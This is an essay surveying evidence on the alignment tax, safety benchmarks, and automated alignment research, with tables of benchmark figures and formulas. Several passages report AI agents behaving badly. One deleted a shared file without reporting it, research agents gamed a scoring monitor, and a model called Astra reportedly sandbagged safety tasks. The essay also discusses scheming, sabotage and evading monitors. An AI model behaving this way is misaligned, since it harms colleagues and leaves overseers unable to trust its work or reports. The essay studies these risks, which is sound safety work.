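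How much the losses mattered depends on what people wanted from the model. In OpenAI's comparison data, only 2.6% of customer prompts were questions about a supplied text, like those in SQuAD, while 45.6% were requests to write something. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. On customers' prompts, raters preferred the FLAN and T0 models to a baseline trained on contractors' example answers only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, but they preferred InstructGPT to the same baseline 73.4% of the time. A model trained for academic tests would therefore have done worse on customers' tasks. The size of an alignment tax, and even whether it is positive or negative, depends on which tasks count as capability.

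### The reversal in larger models

Anthropic ran similar experiments at about the same time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues found that modest alignment interventions did not hurt large models' performance, and that the benefits of these interventions grew with model size. Bai and colleagues then applied full RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and found that it reduced the capability of small models but improved that of large ones.

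RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters much worse on a wide variety of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did as well as before when it contained some. RLHF also improved the programming of models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses".

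Worked examples in a prompt show a model what the user wants, and a model trained with RLHF needs them less. Scale AI found the same pattern when it had two GPT-3.5 models sort reviews. So the bonus probably came mostly from better use of abilities the models already had. Bai and colleagues explain the gain in programming similarly. If capability means what a system can do when it tries, much of this bonus was arguably a gain in alignment that the tests recorded as capability.

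The 2022 result also gave safety researchers a reason to work with large models. Someone who had tried RLHF only on small ones would have concluded that alignment training reduces capability. Bai and colleagues suggested that models near the state of the art may have been necessary to learn the right lessons from alignment research. They described aligned behaviour as "just another capability", which larger models learn more easily without losing others. But they also found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so alignment training still involved trade-offs despite the overall bonus.

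### Safety training on newer models

More recent experiments have again found a tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, gave extra safety training to two open models that could already follow instructions, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used 10,000 examples, with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. The table shows scores before and after this training, and after a modified version designed to reduce the tax.

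| Test | Qwen: before, after, modified | Llama: before, after, modified |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting jailbreaks) | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 73.5, 72.1, 70.6 | 71.1, 69.0, 70.0 |

Safety training made Qwen and Llama far better at resisting jailbreaks but much worse at following instructions, and it barely changed their academic knowledge. This is almost the opposite of the bonus that Anthropic found. One likely reason is that Anthropic was teaching models to be helpful as well as harmless, whereas Qwen and Llama could already follow instructions and had little to gain from alignment training except safety.

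Both models are below Anthropic's threshold of 10 billion parameters, so their results don't directly contradict it. But they are much more capable than models of that size were in 2022. If the bonus had come from capability rather than size, the training should not have reduced their performance much.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference, meaning that an update that makes a model safer also changes weights that support other skills. Their modified training first works out which directions of change affect general abilities, using a small set of ordinary examples. It then removes those directions from each safety update:

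g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the original safety update, the columns of U are the directions to protect, and g′ is the update that remains. Suppose a model had only two weights, and general ability depended only on the first. If g changed the weights by 3 and 4, g′ would change them by 0 and 4.

This recovered most of the lost instruction-following in Qwen and slightly over half in Llama. But the formula is accurate only for small changes and protects only the abilities that the researchers chose to sample. Qwen's academic knowledge fell slightly further than with ordinary safety training. The formula also removes changes that would have improved general ability, so it aims to preserve that ability, not increase it.

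Some of the alignment tax also shifted from lower performance to longer training. The fine-tuning stage took 2 hours 56 minutes with the modified method, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training. Mixing in general data, similar to what OpenAI did for InstructGPT, took over four hours. Across both stages of Qwen's training, mixing also weakened the safety gains, leaving the StrongReject score at 73.2.

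### Alignment data in pre-training

Developers usually begin alignment training after pre-training. By then, a model has already been trained on a lot of text about AI, including stories of evil robots and technical papers about deceptive systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves.

The researchers compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

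The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI 9%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

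The effect lasted through post-training. With the same further training and a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had been trained on good examples.

On seven capability tests, the average score fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added the documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them only near the end. In the first case, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while instruction-following stayed at 62%. Some of this may be chance, because each training run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, too much for the researchers to repeat. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, but a company that competes on benchmark scores might disagree.

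This is one of the clearer examples of alignment and capability not moving together, since alignment improved a lot while capability fell slightly. But the improvement was shown only on multiple-choice questions, and the models were too weak for realistic tests of scheming or sabotage.

The experiment also left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so it doesn't show how large the alignment tax would be for a reasoning model. There is little evidence on that. DeepSeek found that rewarding a model for reasoning in one language, which makes the reasoning easier to read, slightly lowered its coding scores, but readability is a much narrower goal than safety.

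### The argument over negative taxes

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for more methods like RLHF, which make models both safer and more useful. It holds that commercial pressure to build more capable AI is inescapable. If so, companies will use a safety method that has no effect on capability only if they care enough about safety, but a method that improves capability will spread even among companies that care little about alignment, as RLHF did. The ideal method would eliminate the danger of extinction and be so useful that no serious competitor could do without it.

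Its proponents accept that developers may still have to give up some performance for extra safety, but they argue that a good method could leave developers with more of both than they had without it. Apart from RLHF, the evidence is weak. The post cites o1 as proof that rewarding individual reasoning steps improves both safety and capability, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it rewarded o1, and DeepSeek later built R1 by rewarding final answers.

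One commenter objected that the argument uses the wrong comparison. RLHF improves both safety and usefulness because raters reward both. If developers told raters to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably become even more useful, at least to people who dislike refusals. So RLHF has a negative alignment tax compared with a base model, but its safety component has a positive one compared with RLHF aimed only at usefulness. The post's defenders replied that RLHF changes much more than what a model refuses to do.

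Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second has become more relevant. In 2022 a company could choose between selling GPT-3 and selling InstructGPT. No chatbot company today would sell a raw base model, so the practical question is how much safety training to add to a model that already follows instructions. Sun and colleagues measured something close to this and found a positive alignment tax.

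A more serious objection is that the average effect of alignment work on capability may not be what matters for avoiding a catastrophe. Another commenter distinguished this average from the gap in difficulty between building the easiest safe transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) and building the easiest dangerous one. Alignment work can improve capability on average without narrowing that gap.

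Suppose the easiest dangerous system to build is 100 units of research away and the easiest safe one is 130. A method that makes all models more useful might bring both 20 units closer. Its alignment tax is negative, but the safe system still needs 30 more units than the dangerous one, which is now only 80 units away. Another method might bring the safe system 40 units closer without affecting the dangerous one. The safe system would then come first, at 90 units against 100, even if the method made today's chatbots slightly worse.

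The post's defenders accepted the distinction. They said they were celebrating only methods strong enough to steer development towards safe systems, not every capability gain that comes out of alignment research. That is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because a negative tax alone is then no evidence that a method is strong enough. Before-and-after tests can't supply that evidence either, because they measure the average tax, and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a system that doesn't exist yet.

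### How the Safetywashing study worked

A training experiment covers one method at a time. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which safety scores rise as models in general become more capable. Its co-authors included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had urged researchers in 2022 to measure capabilities externalities.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores of many models in a table. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1, which stopped benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varied most from model to model. They called this sum the capabilities score:

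capabilities score of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w₁₂B_i12

In this formula, B_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark. Among 26 chat models, this single number captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of the time.

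Next, the researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%. A result of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

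### Which safety scores rise with capability

The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
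| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
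| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so several of these safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks usually did with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied could be used for safetywashing, because a developer could raise the scores just by training a bigger model.

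QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight. Their high correlations mean that an experiment that reports only better answers to these questions can't show whether better oversight or a more capable system produced them. The correlations don't prove that debate or AI-written criticism is capabilities research.

The negative result for WMDP is nearly true by definition, because more capable models know more and the benchmark counts correct answers about dangerous topics against them. The results for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI are more interesting because these tests measure what a model does. A model needs to understand morality to do well on ETHICS, but it can understand morality perfectly and still flatter the user. In this sample, the tests closest to Christiano's definition of alignment were among those on which more capable models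 scored worse.

Ren and colleagues noticed the contrast between knowledge and behaviour but warned against relying on it without measurement. Their warning is reasonable, because similar-sounding tests can relate to capability very differently. Scores on older robustness tests, which use misleading wording or unusual examples, mostly rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks didn't.

Even the choice of formula can matter. On the same models, two common measures of calibration had very different correlations with accuracy. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and 20.1% for a simpler measure of calibration error. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly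 calibrated, but on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears to be better calibrated.

### Is safety training behind the correlations?

The obvious objection to this method is that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so the training might have raised their safety scores rather than the increase in capability.

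Post-training may have strengthened some of the correlations between alignment benchmarks and capability, but it can't have created most of them, because they also appear in base models, which haven't been through post-training. TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models, compared with 81.2% among chat models. The figures were 64.2% and 78.7% for MT-Bench, and −65.6% and −66.8% for sycophancy. Base models aren't a perfect control, since newer ones may have learned from web pages containing older chatbots' answers.

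A high correlation with capability could also mean either that a problem never needed safety research or that safety research has already solved it. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems with highly correlated benchmarks alone, because ordinary progress will probably solve them. But they also hope researchers will find techniques that make safety improve as models grow. If every developer adopted such a technique, the benchmark's correlation with capability would rise *because* alignment research had succeeded.

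A correlation across models is also weak evidence about overall danger. More capable models make fewer factual mistakes, but they also contain more knowledge about weapons. The figures apply to only one set of models. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating them as training methods change, which is very important because the study's models are all from 2024 or earlier.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

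The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, offers a newer comparison. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

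Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, while several open-weight models had some of the highest.

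The strongest public models are among the best scorers, so capability and good behaviour may be rising together. But greater capability clearly doesn't guarantee honest work. Fable 5.2 is more capable than Opus 5.5 and cheats just as often. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are far more capable than any model in Ren and colleagues' sample, and both cheated in more than half of their runs.

Rates seem to depend heavily on a model's developer, probably because companies differ in how they grade outputs and how hard they try to remove loopholes from their training tasks. Rates can also vary widely within one company. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The drop since 3.8 Flash could come from greater capability, better training or both, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

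Capability can also distort the measurement. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to check the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions for steps outside the task's rules. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because this check may miss some cases. If stronger models are better at hiding what they do, or at recognising when they are being tested, their scores will improve for reasons unrelated to alignment.

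### The researchers

There is much less evidence about the researchers than about the models, but a few well-known papers show considerable overlap between the people working on alignment and on capability. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, but its authors include Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. When Bai and colleagues argued that large models learn alignment in much the same way as other skills, they cited research that Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Tom Henighan had led on larger models. All three also co-wrote Askell and colleagues' 22-author paper on alignment, as did the interpretability researchers Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage.

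These three papers are famous, and two come from the same company, so they can't show how common the overlap is. There are also signs of separation. Ren and colleagues say that scalable oversight has attracted researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but has had limited engagement from the wider field, though they offer this as background and give no figures.

Researchers' attitudes are a little better documented. In a survey reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 65% of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work. The survey shows that most of these researchers are willing to do alignment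 work that might advance capabilities, but it does not show how often their work does so.

Counting a laboratory's safety papers or safety staff would require deciding which work is safety research. Ren and colleagues complain that people often treat work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. If they are right, a laboratory could raise its count by moving a team into its safety department, without changing the team's research. Counting the authors who publish in both fields has the same problem, because someone must first decide which field each paper belongs to.

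Counting citations avoids some of this but can overstate some influences and miss others. A citation count would include the link from induction heads to H3, even though H3's designers might have managed without the work on induction heads, and it would miss any influence of recursive reward modelling on DeepSeek's proof-writer. To do better, someone would have to read a random sample of capabilities papers, check whether each took a method from safety research or only mentioned it, and ask its authors where the idea came from.

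## AI systems that do both kinds of research

Counting authors and citations works only while people do the research, and AI agents now do a growing part of it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the intern is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

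Automation could link alignment and capabilities research more closely than any shared method has. Making a model less sycophantic and making it better at maths both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, so an agent that can do one can probably do the other. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects the abilities needed for alignment experiments and capabilities research to overlap very heavily. He therefore doesn't see speeding up the automation of alignment experiments as a priority, since it seems to be coming anyway.

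Alignment and capability research shared a method in RLHF, and with automation the same AI agents can do both kinds of research. A company can still choose what its agents work on, so progress in each field depends largely on how good the agents are at that kind of research and how much computing power it gets.

### Which alignment research could AI do?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this in a 2025 essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* He focuses on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea he takes from Leike. This is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith thinks one would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that it could then help with the remaining work.

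He sorts research by how people can judge the results. He calls tasks that have a score "number go up" tasks. In capabilities research, the score might be a model's error when it predicts internet text. In alignment research, it might be how often a model flatters users or cheats on tests.

Other alignment research is more like ordinary experimental science. If an agent reports that it has found the mechanism behind a model's lies, other researchers can check whether the experiment was well designed and test the explanation's predictions, though no single score will settle whether the agent is right. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. He thinks much capabilities research is also like this.

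Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, such as working out how an AI might become dangerous or whether an overall safety plan makes sense. People can judge this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree afterwards, as they do in philosophy. He counts the original proposals for debate and recursive reward modelling as conceptual work. Researchers could test those ideas properly only after language models had improved, so a capability advance can turn a conceptual question into an experimental one.

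Cotton-Barratt adds that designing a good benchmark is closer to conceptual research than to running experiments, and is often the hardest part of an experimental project. AI agents may therefore become very good at improving scores on alignment benchmarks before they are competent at choosing what the benchmarks should measure.

Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual breakthroughs. Automated experimenters could test ways of judging conceptual work, for example by studying how well AI assistance helps people assess difficult arguments. He also takes some comfort from commercial incentives, because companies that want AI to devise business strategies or cure cancer also need to judge work that has no simple score. But he worries that companies may solve this problem only after AI has already sped up capabilities research, when little time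 is left for alignment.

### An experiment with Claude as the researcher

The most detailed test so far involves tasks whose results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

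Each problem had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%, and a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark would score zero. This made it hard to succeed by improving on only one or two benchmarks. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for academic knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

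For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, used to look for bad behaviour. The agents didn't eliminate the problems, though. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, they achieved roughly 17% to 29% of the possible improvement, depending on their resources.

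The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. On all seven problems the people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

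An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as their result.

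The methods are mainly an alignment advance, because the models behaved better without becoming noticeably less capable, and the agents were not trying to make them more capable. But little in the set-up is specific to alignment. The same agents would have been doing capabilities research if the researchers had used maths benchmarks instead of sycophancy benchmarks.

### Benchmarks of safety research

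Chen and colleagues' benchmarks measure how a model behaves after an agent has trained it. A benchmark of safety research would instead measure how good different agents are at the research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a large one, not yet built, that would cover many kinds of task. The post also mentions smaller benchmarks for particular areas, such as AuditBench for finding hidden problems in models and SAEScientist-Bench. Capabilities research already has several benchmarks for AI that improves AI, and some companies sell training tasks for it.

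A broad safety benchmark could help researchers decide which tasks to give to which model. It might also get AI companies to compete to build the model that is best at safety research. frmsaul admits a safety breakthrough can speed up capabilities research, as RLHF did, but thinks the extra effect would be small because capabilities research already has so much money and talent.

That reply covers the discoveries an agent might make, but not what it would learn in training. If Cotton-Barratt is right about the overlap, a company that trains a model on thousands of safety experiments will also make it better at capabilities experiments. Using the benchmark only to test models would avoid this, but it would also give companies less help in building a model that is good at safety research.

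### Is AI speeding up capabilities research?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released figures on how well the company's base models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) said he hoped the figures would help AI companies agree on shared safety standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which looked at 13 models tested on OpenAI code that was not in their training data. Until early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

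The figures show faster progress but don't show that AI caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the sudden improvement may come mostly from human work that produced results all at once, followed by larger training runs. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research.

Perplexity is also only one measure of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. Two broader indices of capability show no similar break in trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing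 longer outputs.

The evidence from Anthropic is more direct, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Cotra's summary of the result, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on an internal index between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

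Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra then uses a simple formula in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

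rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, but this is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

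A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, suggests instead that Anthropic may have simply benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed only once, in late 2025. METR saw evidence that the commenter didn't, so METR's view deserves more weight, but the public data fit either explanation.

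AI is very probably speeding up capabilities research at both companies, though nobody outside them can say by how much. OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes agents that speed up its research but still perform unevenly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

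### Does capabilities research gain more because it is easier to score?

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try many ideas because each idea took half an hour to train and the problems showed up in short tests. More serious problems may appear only after an agent has been working for days, and researchers might need many long runs to see them reliably. Some problems have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet.

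Alignment scores are also easier for a model to fake than capability scores. METR's *Notes* page describes a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in an alignment test looks artificial. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well until the test ends, whereas recognising a maths test doesn't help it solve the problems.

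Current models are also least careful on work without a score. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that models do sloppy work and exaggerate their results, probably more often and more visibly on tasks that are difficult or hard to check.

But capabilities research has plenty of tasks like that too. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed one benchmark's automatic tests. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and work out why one failed. In alignment research, Chen and colleagues found ten problems for which the scores were good enough to guide useful work.

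How well a task's results can be scored probably matters more than which field the task belongs to. Capabilities research still seems to have an advantage, because scores capture more of its important results. A better test would be to give the same agents to an alignment team and a capabilities team at one company and measure how much the agents sped up each team's work on projects that experts had rated equally difficult beforehand.

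One response is to create more good metrics for alignment, as frmsaul suggests. Some indirect evidence suggests this could work. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined four measures of AI progress and found that all but one sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on a test that gave models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. If so, models improve fastest at what developers train them to do, and training them on better safety tasks should make them better safety researchers. But this helps less with conceptual work, where the main difficulty is deciding what to score.

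The other response is to reserve computing power for safety. Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of why this matters, if it also applies to alignment research. Suppose AI gives an alignment team ten times as much labour. With the same computing power for experiments, the team makes progress about 3.2 times as fast. If the company also quadruples the team's computing power, that rises to about 6.3 times, but if the company halves the computing power, it falls to about 2.2 times. Computing power would probably matter less for half-hour experiments on small models and more for problems that appear only in long runs. Carlsmith considers a lack of computing power, staff and time an extremely serious risk even for a company that has a trustworthy automated researcher, and he sees no clever way around it. He thinks developers may also have to slow down.

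### The ordering problem

An AI system capable enough to do the best alignment research may already be dangerous if it is misaligned. Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of expert alignment research too, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. His argument is partly reassuring because it implies that somebody should have a model that could help with this research for at least some time before anyone loses control.

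But a model that could help with alignment research might not. One possible reason, which Carlsmith takes very seriously, is scheming, in which an AI deliberately misleads people to gain power. A scheming model could sabotage the research or sandbag, which means holding back its best work.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supports using AI for this research but doubts that it removes the need for people to work on the hardest problems first. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that developers must align the automated researcher itself, which may require them to first solve some of the problems they want it to solve. Whether it does depends on if those problems appear before or after models become good enough at research. He also warns that a company in a race may not have time to wait for the answers.

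Hubinger says researchers have so far mostly encountered the easy version of the problem, in which misaligned models are bad at hiding their misalignment. He is most worried about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because it could reward a model for gathering resources and influence. Training a model to run research projects for months might carry some of the same risk. If so, building the automated researcher to solve misalignment could produce a misaligned model.

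*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain. Agent N and people work together to align the more capable Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Agent N+1 then helps align the next model, and people delegate more of the work each time. The hope is that each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the research stays within the older model's ability. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming.

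Small risks can add up along such a chain. If each of five steps has an independent 95% chance of producing an agent that isn't scheming, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The real risks wouldn't be independent, since a scheming agent would probably make the next step much more likely to fail.

Chen and colleagues tested one link of this chain by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training. The successful method used only about 2,400 training examples. The result is encouraging because developers could use an older model they have had longer to test. But the two models were close in ability (156 and 158 on a general capability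 index), the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten known problems.

GPT-6 Astra has since given researchers reason to take the ordering problem seriously in current models. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. However, according to frmsaul, OpenAI caught Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. The news publication Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sabotaging safety-related tasks it doesn't like. Astra may therefore be better aligned than its predecessor on most work but unreliable on the work that matters most for aligning its successor.

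Hubinger recommends AI control as a second line of defence, so that developers can get useful research even from a model they don't fully trust. A benchmark of safety research could help by showing when a model does worse at this work than its other abilities would predict. It would be harder to tell whether the model was holding back or just bad at the work. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company would probably be unable to catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly.

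## Whether alignment methods come before, with or after the capabilities they govern

If developers plan to have AI systems align their own successors, they need ways of checking the first automated researcher before they rely on it. Earlier alignment methods give some evidence of how often this kind of research is ready when people need it. The table gives four dates for nine of these methods: the idea, the first demonstration, routine use, and the arrival of the capability that made the method necessary. The last column counts years from the arrival of that capability, so −3 means three years early and +2 means two years late.

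| Method | Idea | First shown working | Routine use | Capability that made it necessary | Lags for idea, demonstration, routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, which trains a model on people's comparisons | 2011 | 2017 | 2022 | 2020: GPT-3 | −9, −3, +2 |
| Debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge | 2018 | 2018 | None known | 2025: proofs that people are slow to check | −7, −7, not yet |
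| Process supervision, which rewards each step of reasoning | 2022 | 2022 | None known with human labels | 2024: reasoning models | −2, −2, not yet |
| Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2022: chatbots for the public | 0, 0, +1 |
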